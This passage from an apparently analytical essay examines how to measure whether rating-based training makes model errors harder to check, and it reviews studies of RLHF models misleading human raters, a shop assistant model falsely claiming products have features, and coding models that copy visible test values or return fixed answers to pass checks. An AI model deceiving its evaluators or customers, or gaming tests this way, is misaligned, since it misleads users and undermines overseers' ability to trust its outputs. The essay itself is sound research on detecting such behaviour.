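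The same rise can occur without any skew. If B made as many errors as A in each class but wrote more persuasively, raters might miss 92% of its hard-to-check errors instead of 80%. The overall miss rate would again be 68%.

Let s be the hard-to-check share of errors, and let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates for checkable and hard-to-check errors. The overall miss rate is

M = (1 − s) × m₁ + s × m₂

and its change from A to B is

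change in M = (change in s) × (m₂ − m₁) + (1 − s) × (change in m₁) + s × (change in m₂)

where s, m₁ and m₂ outside the words "change in" are averages of their values at A and B. Demographers split a change in a country's death rate in the same way, into a part due to the ages of its people and a part due to the death rates at each age.

In the invented dataset, the first term is 13.3 points × 0.6 = 8 points, and the others are zero. In the example with more persuasive writing, the first two terms are zero and the last is 0.667 × 12 points = 8 points. The terms can also cancel. If raters had improved with practice and their miss rate in each class had been 8 points lower at B, the overall miss rate would have stayed at 60% despite the skew.

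The first term could hardly explain the 24-point rise in the reading task. With miss rates of 20% and 80%, the hard-to-check share would have to rise from about 40% to 80%, which means a ratio of rate ratios of 6 if the mix of claims is constant. If the classes are types of question, the first term cannot explain any of the rise. Both checkpoints were wrong on every question used for the miss rate, so the mix of questions was identical before and after training. Each question had only one wrong answer, so the two checkpoints also gave the same answers and differed only in their arguments. The result therefore shows that the same wrong answers became more convincing, which is a different finding from skew.

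Two wrong programs for the same problem can contain different bugs, so the type of error could shift in the programming task. Evaluators often began by looking for code that might read past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer such errors, and some of its wrong programs passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. This fits a shift towards bugs that are harder to find. But the model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which could hide any bug. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would have to classify each bug by type and compare error rates within each type.

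The study can still support a test for skew because every output has a reference label. An analyst could ask a separate panel to rate how hard each question is to check, then compare error rates between the classes without judging the outputs again.

### A dispute about what the training shows

The study's explanation for its results is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut passages off so early that the reading model rarely received enough text to answer the question. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of examples lacked the necessary information. The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check it.

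Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model, in which reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to the newer Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. When they again left out part of the text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the older model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

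According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the judges' information on purpose, because human evaluators in practice do not see everything either. The first author pointed out that judges in earlier work had also lacked the full passage. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other sources of information, and that the paper did not mention the restriction.

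The criticism is mainly about what caused the higher miss rates. People did miss more errors in the trained model's outputs, but this may be weak evidence about ordinary training in which the model and the reward model can read the passage. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the miss rate would still rise after the corrections. They also did not retrain the models for the other two settings. In programming, the software cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited outputs to 384 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have encouraged dense code.

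The reproduction raises another difficulty for a test of skew, because its trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. A model that always answers "A" is wrong whenever the answer is "B", no matter how hard the question is to check. If the original trained models behaved the same way and the correct letters were randomly assigned, their error rate would be about 50% in every class. The corrected run would be much more informative, because its error rate fell from 51% to 28% and an analyst could test whether it fell less on questions that are hard to check.

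### False claims and what the model knew

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did compare changes between two classes. In their simulated shop, an assistant can see product details but the customer sees only the price. For the cheapest of three products, the researchers varied whether the details given to the assistant listed the feature the customer wanted as present, listed it as absent or left it unspecified, with 1,200 scenarios for each case. Another language model judged whether the assistant claimed the feature was present, claimed it was absent or expressed uncertainty.

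The trained models came from an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained them on simulated ratings. A larger language model played the customer and chose the better of two interactions without seeing the product details. When a feature was absent, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters claimed it was present 11.8% of the time before this training and 67.9% afterwards. When the feature was unspecified, the rate of unsupported claims that it was present rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

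Liang and colleagues compared these changes with a *Breslow–Day test*, which tests whether two odds ratios are equal. The p-value was 0.00009, and they concluded that training increases deception more when the truth is unknown. The published percentages also allow the other measures, with "unspecified" in place of the hard-to-check class:

| Replies counted as wrong | Feature unspecified | Feature absent | Ratio of rate ratios | Ratio of odds ratios | Difference in differences |
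|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only claims that the feature is present | 20.9% to 84.5% | 11.8% to 67.9% | 0.70 | 1.30 | +7.5 points |
| All replies that differ from what the assistant knew | 37.7% to 90.3% | 38.1% to 74.2% | 1.23 | 3.3 | +16.5 points |

In the first row, the direction of the result depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. If each percentage came from 1,200 independent replies, the log of the ratio of rate ratios would be 3.5 standard errors below zero, and the difference in differences would be 3.3 standard errors above zero.

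The reported p-value may also be too small. The test statistic is close to what 6,000 independent replies per cell would give, but the researchers ran five evaluation rounds on 1,200 scenarios, and repeated replies to the same scenario are not independent. With 1,200 independent replies per cell, the p-value for the ratio of odds ratios would be about 0.08. Clustering the standard errors by scenario would account for both the repeated replies and the use of related scenarios in all four cells.

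The second row is more convincing because the two classes had almost the same error rate before training. The larger rise in one class is therefore larger on any scale. However, this row counts some evasive replies as errors. If an assistant knows a feature is absent but expresses uncertainty, it withholds information without making a false claim about the product.

In the third type of scenario, where the feature was present, replies that differed from what the assistant knew fell from 12.5% to 2.2%. This suggests that much of the change came from training making the model more likely to say that products had the desired feature, whether or not they did. Its errors fell where "yes" was the right answer and rose everywhere else. This pattern produces skew between present and absent features on every scale, even though customers could check neither.

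The simulated customers could not see the product details, so claims about both absent and unspecified features were hard to check. The difference between the two is therefore not skew by verifiability. A closer test within the same shop would compare claims about features with claims about the price, which customers could see.

Liang and colleagues also found that *unverified claims*, which they define as confident assertions without evidence, became much more common in the shop after training. This is a change in what the model writes, and a conditional error rate cannot be calculated from it because it does not show how many of the claims were wrong.

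### Errors by difficulty

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered geography and science questions, and transformed information such as lists and schedules. Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, based on people's estimates of what percentage of others would get it wrong. The researchers asked each question with 15 different wordings.

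Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but even the best models made errors on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones. If difficulty stood in for verifiability, this skew would be the opposite of what the argument about ratings predicts. But the two models may differ in much more than their training on ratings, and difficulty is an unreliable substitute for verifiability.

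In a second experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants had to decide whether a model's output was right. They reliably caught wrong answers only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. A long anagram may be hard to solve, but anyone can check a proposed solution by comparing the letters. An analyst testing for skew could use participants' success in judging each type of question as its verifiability score, as long as the judgements came from a separate set of outputs.

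The way analysts count refusals can also change the comparison. Zhou and colleagues classified replies as correct, incorrect or *avoidant*, which includes refusals and text that does not answer the question. Models with instruction training or human feedback gave more correct answers than the raw models, but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided fewer questions. Suppose a raw model answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 25 wrong, while its trained version answers all 100 and gets 45 wrong. Errors per question rise from 25% to 45%, but errors per answer fall from 50% to 45%. Both figures are useful, but only errors per answer is a conditional error rate for the claims a model makes. If avoidance falls more in one class than in the other, the two figures can show skew in different directions.

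Nine of the comparisons pair a raw model with a trained version that had the same pretraining. Six of these use BLOOM models, whose extra training used a mixture of tasks and no human ratings. Only the three LLaMA pairs used human feedback, even fewer than the five pairs in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*. Thousands of questions can give a precise estimate of skew within each pair, but three pairs provide little evidence about training on ratings in general.

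The experiment by Pang, Ye and colleagues, which covered both obvious and elusive errors, comes closer to measuring skew by verifiability, but its reward did not come from ratings.

### Visible and hidden code tests

Programming offers a more direct way to separate errors that a checker catches from errors that it misses. The checker catches an error if the program fails a visible test, and misses it if the program passes every visible test but fails a hidden one.

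*Countdown-Code* (2026) compares a base model with versions after training on examples and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, up to three tests per problem were visible. The reported rate is the number of confirmed cases of cheating divided by the number of solutions that passed the visible tests. This denominator is well justified, because a model that failed every visible test would otherwise have a cheating rate of zero, which would be no evidence of how it would behave if it wrote more capable code.

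This rate cannot detect skew by itself, because it ignores the programs that fail visible tests. These invented results for 1,000 programs per checkpoint illustrate the problem:

| Result | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails a visible test | 400 | 100 |
| Passes visible tests, fails a hidden test | 150 | 225 |
| Passes all tests | 450 | 675 |

Between the two checkpoints, the share of programs that failed a visible test fell by three quarters, from 40% to 10%. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that failed a hidden test stayed at 25%. The ratio of the hidden rate ratio to the visible one is therefore 1/0.25 = 4. Part of this difference may arise because checkpoint B passes the visible tests on harder problems, which adds those problems to the hidden-test comparison.

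*Countdown-Code* also counts only solutions that copy values from the visible tests or return fixed answers designed to pass them. It therefore leaves out ordinary bugs that the visible tests miss, which a test of skew should count as errors. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly report cheating as a share of passing solutions in *HACKTRACE*. The share was 82% to 91% when they trained a coding model without a strong penalty for cheating. Zhang counted all wrong programs, whatever the cause, and protected the analysis by not allowing any total to be calculated until the written plan had been signed.

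*SpecBench* (2026) instead uses the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests for longer programming tasks. Subtracting one model's gap from another's gives the difference in differences. More capable models had smaller gaps, mostly because they failed fewer hidden tests. Nearly all the models had almost perfect visible scores, so the gap was close to the proportion of hidden tests failed. With so few visible failures, the ratio of rate ratios would be unstable. *SpecBench* also compares different models rather than checkpoints of one model.

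Tests that accept wrong solutions may be concentrated in certain tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used a language model to find 28 tasks whose tests accepted wrong code. Across 134 public submissions, the pass rate was 28.6 points higher on these tasks than on others of the same human-rated difficulty. When the auditors randomly assigned the label "hackable" to tasks of similar difficulty and solution size, at most 1 of 2,000 draws produced a gap this large. Most of the gap was related to whether the fault-finding model could pass a task at all, so the vulnerable tasks may also have been easier for models. Like shuffling class labels within one checkpoint, this test shows a difference between classes of task, but not whether the difference grew during training.

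*EvilGenie* (2025) found that newer and more capable reasoning models from Anthropic exploited the tests less often, but its data could not rule out the possibility that this behaviour had moved to harder tasks. Testing that explanation requires estimating the interaction between model version and task difficulty, not just the overall rate.

To test for skew directly, an analyst could run every program from both checkpoints on every visible and hidden test, including programs that fail the visible ones. Each test would then be a fixed slot, with a right or wrong result for each checkpoint. The hidden tests should cover similar functions to the visible ones and start with similar failure rates. Otherwise, a difference in difficulty could again look like a difference in verifiability. A control run rewarded on both sets of tests would help separate the effect of hiding the tests from the effect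 of training.
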